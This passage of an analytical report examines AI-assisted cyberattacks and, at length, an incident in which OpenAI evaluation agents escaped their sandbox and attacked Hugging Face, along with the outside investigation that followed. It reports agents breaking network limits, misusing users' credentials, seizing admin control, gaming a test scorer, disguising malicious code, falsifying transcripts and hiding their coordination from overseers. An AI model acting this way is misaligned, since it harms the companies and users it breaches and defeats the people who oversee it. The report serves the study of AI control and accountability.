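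Neither AI company could establish what the attacker had reached inside the agencies. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco's government said that only federal networks had been affected. In December, Mexican officials had said they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but it is unclear whether these were the same breaches.

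A third security firm, Oasis Security, supported some of Gambit's account. *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes files that the firm says came from the attacker's server, including Claude logs that begin on 27 December 2025, copies of databases, and keys that could let the attacker return to compromised systems. Its list of targets does not include Jalisco or the electoral institute, so it does not support Gambit's claims about those two bodies. The omission does not prove the denials right, because Oasis did not present the list as complete.

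| Organisation named by Gambit | Its response | Evidence from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | No immediate comment; SC Media says it dismissed the report | Oasis Security reports files that may be copies of tax data |
| National electoral institute | Had identified no breach | Not named by Oasis |
| Jalisco state | Denied a breach | Not named by Oasis |
| State of Mexico | No immediate comment | Not named by Oasis |
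| Michoacán and Tamaulipas states | No immediate comment | Oasis lists both as targets |
| Mexico City civil registry | No immediate comment | Oasis lists civil registry systems and Mexico City |
| Monterrey water utility | No immediate comment | Dragos found a significant compromise of its office network |

Dragos worked on Gambit's investigation, and Oasis may have read many of the same files, so the three reports are not fully independent. Palo Alto Networks had its own evidence, having observed an intruder's commands on a victim's machine in April 2026, during a campaign that affected a Mexican transport organisation. While tracing the campaign's infrastructure, it found the server address that Oasis had published, and it linked the activity to Gambit's case.

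If that link is right, Anthropic's bans did not end the operation. The attackers' infrastructure was still active in June, and it included NextChat, an open-source interface that lets users switch between models from different companies. Palo Alto Networks' evidence that AI wrote the April scripts is weaker. The company relied on the repeated small fixes and numbered versions, which a person working by trial and error could also produce.

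Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so, like Anthropic, it had a commercial reason to seek attention. But confirmation from Anthropic and work by other firms make it very unlikely that Gambit invented the campaign.

### The FortiGate campaign

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported its case on 20 February 2026, five days before Gambit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026). Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls control the traffic entering an organisation's network and can let staff connect from outside. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker compromised more than 600 of them between 11 January and 18 February.

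AWS investigators found a server that hosted the attacker's malicious tools, along with AI-generated attack plans, source code and configuration files stolen from victims. These files were unencrypted and open to the public, and AWS used them to reconstruct the attacker's method. The attacker scanned the internet for exposed FortiGate management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on those that did not require a second form of identification. A successful login gave the attacker the device's configuration, which contained recoverable passwords and a map of the internal network. The attacker then used the passwords to enter the network and look for its central directory of accounts and its backup servers.

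AWS says the attacker used AI at every stage. The attacker used at least two commercial services, one as the main planner and tool developer and another for extra help inside particular networks. The attacker once submitted the entire internal layout of a victim's network, with working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach more systems. AWS does not report whether the plan worked.

For some of the tools, AWS inferred AI's role from the style of the code. The comments repeated the names of functions, more effort had gone into formatting than into making the tool work well, and the code failed on unusual inputs. An inexperienced human programmer could also write such code. The AI-generated plans on the same server make AWS's inference reasonable, but a log of a model writing the code would be stronger evidence.

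The attacker's notes recorded many failures. Some targets had patched their software or closed the ports the attacks needed, and some attacks did not work on the target's operating system. The attacker could not compile custom exploits or work out why an attack had failed, and usually moved on to an easier victim. The notes described the main systems of one organisation that the attacker had already entered as "well-protected".

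The number of devices overstates how many organisations suffered a serious intrusion. Some groups of devices belonged to the same organisation or to a company that managed networks for others. AWS confirmed that the attacker had copied complete credential databases but did not say from how many victims. It said the targeting of backup servers was consistent with preparation for ransomware but did not report that the attacker had deployed any.

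AWS argued that the campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That claim is more plausible for the tools than for the break-ins. Six hundred devices in 39 days is about 15 a day, and ordinary scripts could scan for exposed pages and try common passwords at that rate. AI probably helped more afterwards, when the attacker had to sort through hundreds of configurations and plan attacks on unfamiliar networks.

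AWS did not name the victims or the AI providers, so readers cannot ask either for confirmation. Its post included two internet addresses that the attacker had used, and any organisation with a FortiGate firewall could search its logs for them. But AWS warned that such searches would have limited value because the attacker relied on tools that legitimate testers also use.

Amazon is only partly an outsider to the AI industry, because it sells access to AI models, including its own. It did not identify the models in this case, so readers cannot tell whether it had a commercial interest in them. Still, the post gives defenders advice that has little to do with AI. AWS said the campaign succeeded because of exposed management pages, weak passwords and the lack of a second login check. Fixing any of these would have blocked many of the break-ins, whichever model the attacker used.

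### PromptLock and a withdrawn ransomware figure

ESET (2025) found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files. The program sent fixed prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that could run on a local machine. The model responded with short scripts, which the program ran to list the victim's files, inspect them, copy selected data out and encrypt it. ESET also saw signs of a function for destroying data, which the programmers had apparently not implemented.

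ESET was right about much of what PromptLock's code could do. It also wrote that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. But its headline claim was that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, and in a press release of 27 August it called the threat "very real". Some coverage soon left out ESET's caveats. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* says ESET had announced a discovery "in the wild", which usually means that criminals are using the malware.

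Researchers at New York University had built the program to show that a language model could carry out a ransomware attack. They uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, where ESET found it without knowing where it came from. The researchers contacted ESET and explained the confusion to the press, as iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports.

NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned of its mistake two days after announcing the discovery. ESET dated the update to its post 3 September, eight days after the announcement. If the university's account is right, the post stayed uncorrected for about six days after the company knew.

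The correction was easier because ESET had described the prompts, the model and the programming languages, and had published digital fingerprints for seven samples, which let the researchers recognise their own work. No AI company could have produced this evidence from its customer records, because the program ran an open-weight model locally.

After the correction, ESET still maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, while NYU said they were not actual malware. The two largely agree on what the code does but disagree about whether a research prototype should count as ransomware. PromptLock was not used in a criminal attack, so it does not help legislators measure how often criminals use AI in attacks.

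A working paper from MIT Sloan, the management school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the much broader claim that about 80 percent of ransomware attacks were AI-driven. The school withdrew the paper in late 2025. To support such a percentage, researchers would need a representative sample of attacks, a definition of "AI-driven" and evidence of how the attackers worked in each case. The definition matters because few people would call an attack AI-driven if the criminal only asked a chatbot to polish the ransom note. Evidence of how attackers worked is hard to get. Gambit and AWS each had it for one campaign, and only because the attackers had failed to protect their servers.

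### What recovered files can and cannot settle

Files recovered from an attacker's server can fill some of the gaps in an AI developer's records. The files from Mexico covered the attacker's use of both Claude and OpenAI's models, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could see in full. Such files can also include tools that the attacker used without AI, stolen data, and notes on failed attempts. More than one firm can examine the same files, which is how Dragos could add to Gambit's findings on the water utility.

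Some of these files are much better evidence than others. A copy of an agency's database is strong evidence that someone obtained its data. An AI-generated report of a successful intrusion is weaker evidence, because models sometimes invent results, as Claude did when GTG-1002 used it. Oasis Security treated a file summarising an attack on a database as confirmation that the attack had worked. That file would prove little by itself, but Oasis also reported finding extracted records.

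Investigators have learned less from the files about who the attackers were. AWS said it had comprehensive visibility into the FortiGate attacker's methods, but it could establish only the attacker's language, probable motive and rough level of skill. Gambit did not believe that the attacker in the Mexican case worked for a foreign government but named no group, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracked. A developer's account records could help identify attackers, since they may connect the activity to other accounts or earlier campaigns.

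This method also gives investigators a biased sample of attackers. People who leave their plans and stolen data on an open server are likely to be less careful than most attackers, and may be less skilled. Reports that depend on such mistakes will therefore tend to feature amateurs who gained a lot from AI, and will leave out professional groups that used the same models but protected their files.

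### How public bodies repeated the reports

ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, relayed Gambit's findings within a week. Its *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) refers to at least ten government agencies "including one financial institution", whereas Paganini counted the institution separately. ThaiCERT also relayed ESET's announcement in *PromptLock*, which calls the program "first-ever" in its headline but includes ESET's view that it was a proof of concept.

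The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists both cases in its AI incident monitor. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated and do not represent the organisation's official views. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) acknowledges the official denials but treats the breach as established based on "the report and expert analysis", without distinguishing between the agencies. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), dated a day before ESET's correction, correctly identifies PromptLock as research and notes that it had caused no harm.

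Miranda used the Mexican case to argue for clearer regulation of AI and stronger security standards. She called it the second known incident involving Claude, after GTG-1002, although Anthropic had already reported the GTG-2002 intrusions in August 2025. Her argument for stronger standards is more persuasive. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada commits them to cooperate on cybersecurity but sets no minimum level of security for government systems. Mexican companies have to give the tax authority their data whether or not it can protect that data. A minimum standard would apply to the agencies that hold the data, and it would still help if an attacker used an open-weight model that no developer could monitor.

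## The Hugging Face breach and how the account of it changed

Hugging Face and OpenAI, which developed the attacking models, both had extensive records of the July 2026 breach and published what they found, whereas Gambit and AWS had to work from files that attackers had left exposed. Hugging Face and OpenAI revised their accounts several times over the next six weeks. The fullest versions are Hugging Face's forensic account of 27 July and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

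### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find a flaw in software and write code to exploit it. The company ran the models without the safeguards used in its public products and let some agents reason for far longer than customers can. Each agent ran in a sandbox without a direct internet connection and could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network.

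Some of the tasks may have been impossible to solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in messages they left for one another in Artifactory. On 8 July agents got past the network restrictions and reached the internet. The next day an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and the application became a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

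The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working login tokens for Hugging Face users' accounts in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Early on 11 July agents used a malicious dataset to obtain credentials from Hugging Face's live systems, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines that work together.

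On 12 July the agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file of material for CyberGym, a related test. On 13 July they copied source code and opened a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The change never reached the company's products.

### Detection and the first two disclosures

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing about OpenAI's test. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals that pointed to a compromise. Staff closed the routes into the network, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. They also improved the alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed their response.

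Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which contained real attack code, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the models that attacked Hugging Face.

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it had found no tampering with public models or datasets but was still checking whether the attacker had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, presented the breach as a shift towards "AI-led operations".

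The next day OpenAI identified the attacker as a combination of its own models, "including GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". It said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but both statements later needed qualification.

Some coverage attributed statements to OpenAI that the company had not written. Fatimah (2026), for example, was headlined *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, but OpenAI's post named more than one model and did not use the word "rogue".

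### The revisions of late July

OpenAI's first post left out much of what other companies needed to know. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident.

Hugging Face was the first to publish more detail. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructed the attack from the company's own platform logs and from agent logs that its staff had recovered from the application on Modal while trying to stop the intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily figures, including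 7,677 actions on 11 July, or 44 percent of the total.

Hugging Face had left the question about customers open on 16 July. According to the forensic account, the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they had read were operational data about search queries.

On 28 July, OpenAI added to its post, saying that the "pre-release model" was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The correction was commercially important because the first description had implied that the model responsible might soon be on sale.

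OpenAI also disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They only read from the other two. OpenAI had found a few more such cases in other evaluations. On 29 July, the company named CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research as outside reviewers.

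The August report complicates two of these assurances. On 28 July OpenAI had written that the prototype was deactivated, but it found another version from the same model family and shut that down on 29 July. The report also disclosed that a third model had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, though its later training was different. The disclosure did not contradict OpenAI's July statement about upcoming models, which covered only the exploitation of Hugging Face. But readers of that statement could easily have concluded that the problem had nothing to do with the models OpenAI was preparing to sell.

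JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, supported part of OpenAI's explanation. Its release notes credited OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities, according to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a commentary on Hugging Face's account (Willison, 2026). This is good evidence that the flaws were real, but it does not establish when the agents found them or what they used them for.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

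At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI explained how it had linked the breach to its own agents. After Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI had contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, while OpenAI's technical report dates it to 17 July.

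On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. While investigating, it had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same storage account.

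OpenAI's July statement that its security team discovered the activity internally is only partly right. The team discovered a later attack on OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the later attack would not have happened and the team would not have received that alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the breach to OpenAI, because its evidence included the company's server address.

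### Warning signs and other additions in August

According to the technical report, agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. By early July, agents had repeatedly got around OpenAI's restrictions, and different groups of staff had noticed some of this.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Tried to get round network limits during training, and left notes asking other agents for files | The report describes no response at the time |
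| 26 May | Reached the internet, and used exposed tokens to create repositories on Hugging Face | An internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26 to 27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the service and blocked the known routes |
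| 7 to 8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | OpenAI had restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July |

Poor communication contributed to the failure. On-call staff recognised in June that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI acknowledged in August that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

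On 26 May, more than six weeks before the main intrusion, agents used other people's exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July breach, and it happened in an unrelated research project. It was still unauthorised use of users' accounts, though on a much smaller scale than in July.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that the public account changed because the evidence changed. This explanation fits Hugging Face, whose first disclosure came within days and stated what was still uncertain, better than it fits OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff knew about the June alert and the July outage before the company's first post, but none of its July updates mentioned either. OpenAI may have needed time to work out how the events were related, but it could have disclosed earlier that it had stopped and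 restarted the same tests days before the breach.

The August report also specified what each model did. The internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out the main chain of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. One of its agents repeated a break-in method that other agents had already used, and Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Other GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied or read small amounts of private data. The model's role is relevant to public risk because customers could already use a version of it with its normal safeguards, but its agents had help from the stronger model's discoveries.

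OpenAI's explanation of the motive also became more complicated. In July it had described a narrow search for test answers. In a companion post to the August report, it disclosed that most of the agents had already obtained the secret code they needed by cheating. They had read the published version of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they got the code. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. Some agents had also stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

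### What the two companies could confirm independently

Both companies' records support the intrusion itself, but much of the explanation for it rests on OpenAI's alone.

| Claim | Evidence from Hugging Face | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into live systems between 11 and 13 July | Platform logs | Records of the agents' actions |
| Both companies were investigating the same intrusion | Stolen credentials it had already replaced, and OpenAI's server address | The same credentials, among the agents' stored files |
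| The agents were looking for test answers | The datasets they opened, and logs from the application on Modal | The agents' written reasoning |
| Two OpenAI models took part | None in its first disclosure, which left the model unidentified | Internal test records |
| No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face | Logs that could not show who had started the agents | Test instructions and the agents' reasoning |
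| Agents had broken restrictions since the spring | None published | Internal logs and alerts |
| OpenAI's customer data was unaffected | None | OpenAI's own investigation |

OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account of 27 July, so that account is not fully independent. The disclosure of 16 July is fully independent, and it already contained the main facts about the break-in. On the points that only OpenAI could document, its admissions deserve more trust than its reassurances, because it had little to gain by inventing two months of missed warnings and an obvious interest in finding that its customers were safe.

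SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, reports that a security firm's monitoring found two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used for storage. The firm retrieved 510 of the 544 files it had catalogued there, including the agents' tools and stolen data. The upload times span less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July, but the firm collected the files without relying on either company's logs.

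In September, researchers from the startup Parse and several other organisations published a much larger collection. They had reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code by following chains of shortened web links that the agents had created. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face confirmed the material matched its own findings. The company had known that the agents used link shorteners but had not known about this list of links, which had stayed public for more than two months.

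The researchers also found that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages and tried to delete evidence of their work. OpenAI had acknowledged that agents got into Hugging Face's messaging platform, but reported little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the software that graded the tests. The deletions don't necessarily contradict this, since agents might have removed files to fool the grader or to avoid interfering with one another. But they give outsiders a reason to check OpenAI's conclusion against the public data.

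### The harm to Hugging Face and its users

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal network, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services.

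The direct harm to customers was much smaller. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only the five customer datasets and the search data, and had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. But the agents put some of the private data they took, part of it encrypted, in public repositories. The public links that Parse's researchers found had contained Hugging Face access keys. Hugging Face told the researchers that it had revoked all the keys in July.

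Dubach cautions that even if nobody shipped an unauthorised package, somebody may have had the access to do so. For example, Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean, and nothing since has contradicted that. But the agents had also modified a private code repository, which could have put the company's software at risk if they had been trying to sabotage it. The harm stayed limited partly because Hugging Face intervened and partly, it seems, because the agents were mostly after test material.

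Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. Neither its first disclosure nor OpenAI's technical report estimates the cost. Outside Hugging Face, agents misused several people's accounts and took control of a Modal customer's application. Modal said that neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers was breached. OpenAI found no wider effect on the service where the agents had stored most of their files.

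### What the breach shows about loss of control

OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task under reduced safeguards. The events in May are the best evidence against the argument that the models therefore did roughly what their operator asked and that the only failure was a weak sandbox. On 8 May, an agent tried to get past its network restrictions while completing a spreadsheet, and on 12 May, another asked for outside help because it needed a protein database. Neither task called for hacking. OpenAI also found that probing of systems outside the task had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it.

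The agents' reasoning also shows that they did not simply misunderstand the limits of the test. One wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized", and then continued the attack. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical. Nobody at OpenAI had approved the attack, and the company was not running its usual monitoring of models' reasoning during these tests.

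Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The comparison helps in thinking about responsibility, but Morris released his program onto the internet deliberately, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off it. The stronger criticism of OpenAI is that it restarted the tests after finding that its agents had taken over part of its network.

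The breach is weaker evidence about how the public versions of these models behave. OpenAI found that its product settings made such behaviour far rarer, but this came from preliminary experiments on one kind of test and does not show how the models would behave on long tasks elsewhere.

The agents did not escape human control permanently. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets from its cloud systems. It had blocked new tests by the following day, and its report describes no attempt by the agents to prevent either step. Stopping the tests worked much better than repairing the sandbox. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, agents were back on the internet within two days.

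## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI holds almost all the evidence about why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in late July 2026 it let three outside researchers examine part of it at its offices. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and how they misbehave. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research and worked on the case under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

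METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits to run OpenAI's models on the data. The investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 worth.

### How two days became six

The investigators originally had two days, ending on 31 July. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the message board the agents had used to contact one another. The copy arrived late on the last day.

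OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell how much the search had missed. On a second visit on 5 and 6 August, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the investigators had transcripts of roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

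OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and found a likely source for six more. They estimated that they now had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

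This check makes the report much more credible. If OpenAI had withheld many transcripts, the investigators would have found many messages without authors, as they did on the second visit. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not detect anything missing from both.

The investigators nearly published a much weaker report. On 3 August they offered to publish using the data they already had, with clear warnings about the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything they had asked for would take substantially longer. It provided the fuller data only after the tracing exercise showed how large the gaps were. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had successfully falsified some of the transcripts.

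### Numbers and motives

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and around 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent used the board. But of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent took part in it. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work, sending about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others.

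The investigators also revised the public explanation of the motive. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), published the day after OpenAI came forward, described a plot to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to reject codes obtained by cheating.

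To study the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
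| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in solutions or records. The first account was therefore incomplete rather than wrong. The investigators did not have time to check carefully how they had sorted the agents, so the ranking of the groups by size is more reliable than the exact numbers.

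The revised motive is more worrying in one respect, because many agents were trying to defeat a check on their behaviour. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, emphasised this in a September article for *The Guardian*. They wrote that the agents' goal "wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it", and that the agents hoped to fool the automated scoring system. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), which quotes the article at length, says instead that the agents hid their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of that. The clearest examples of deception aimed at people involved Hugging Face. In one, an agent labelled a malicious change to the company's code as temporary diagnostics.

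The agents' ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. In one exception, an agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent accepted the veto.

A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none that did so. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A developer could fix the second problem fairly easily by giving agents a channel for reports, but agents that do not see reporting as their job might ignore it.

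### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, so a transcript alone cannot prove what an agent did. The falsified entries they found were small experiments and easy to recognise, and they saw no case of an agent falsifying entries to hide a serious action. However, their automated search missed at least one agent they knew had falsified entries, and more skilful falsification would be harder to detect.

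There is a similar uncertainty about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but found no successful attempt, and they thought the copy was unlikely to have changed in any important way.

Investigators can check the transcripts of the agents' actions against Hugging Face's own logs. They have no outside record against which to check the agents' reasoning, which is the main evidence of motive. The agents did little to disguise that reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. This is somewhat reassuring here, but agents that expected their reasoning to be read might behave differently.

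Lawmakers who require developers to keep records should consider where those records are stored. A developer could preserve every transcript and still have unreliable evidence if its agents could alter the entries. Logs stored where agents cannot write to them would be much more useful to an investigator.

### The terms of access

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' attempts in May to get round their restrictions and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. Without the May incidents, the investigators could not test the argument that the breach was only a hacking exercise that went too far.

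The outside investigators saw only one transcript from the part of the agreed period before 6 July. According to OpenAI, rebuilding Artifactory that day erased the agents' earlier messages.

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, how they had reasoned and whether they had concealed their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators answered that it had, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable, though the answer also suits OpenAI because it places part of the cause outside its models.

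METR had published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR wanted. OpenAI provided only some of it.

| What METR had proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model behind most of the attack |
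| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, some with missing sections |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Excluded, with all questions about how the behaviour arose in training |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes would work | Excluded |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, with more time elsewhere for writing |

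The two sides also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Legislators deciding what to require of developers would particularly want to know about these. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not confirm its claims, so citing their work as an endorsement of the report would be a mistake.

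OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. According to a statement on the first page, it removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text. One of those removals was information about how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

The private version of the report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations. The investigators paraphrased other passages, and marked both the paraphrases and the places where they were unsure of the meaning. Readers of the public version cannot compare the paraphrases with the original text. This matters most for the findings on motive, because small differences in wording can change what an agent appears to have intended.

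Besides OpenAI's conditions, the volume of material limited the investigation. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), too many for the three investigators to read. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read all of it.

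The model made serious mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its summary of the disguised change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which could have made their report too charitable. They noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out.

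A model from another developer could have checked some of this work. OpenAI might have refused to send confidential records to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

METR's relationship with the industry is another possible source of bias. The investigators wrote in a footnote that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". They worried that the investigation might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and acknowledged that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, but readers cannot correct for it without knowing which passages it affected.

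### Whether voluntary access is enough

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter found the restrictions surprising but noted that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back. The commenter wondered whether the company was mostly protecting research secrets about the model behind the attack. That motive would better explain the removal of material about the model's training than the exclusion of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes.

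Arnold and Llerena objected to the arrangement itself, writing that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". This is slightly too broad, since Hugging Face had studied its own logs without needing OpenAI's permission. But the objection is correct about what OpenAI's staff knew and why they restarted the tests, which those logs could not show.

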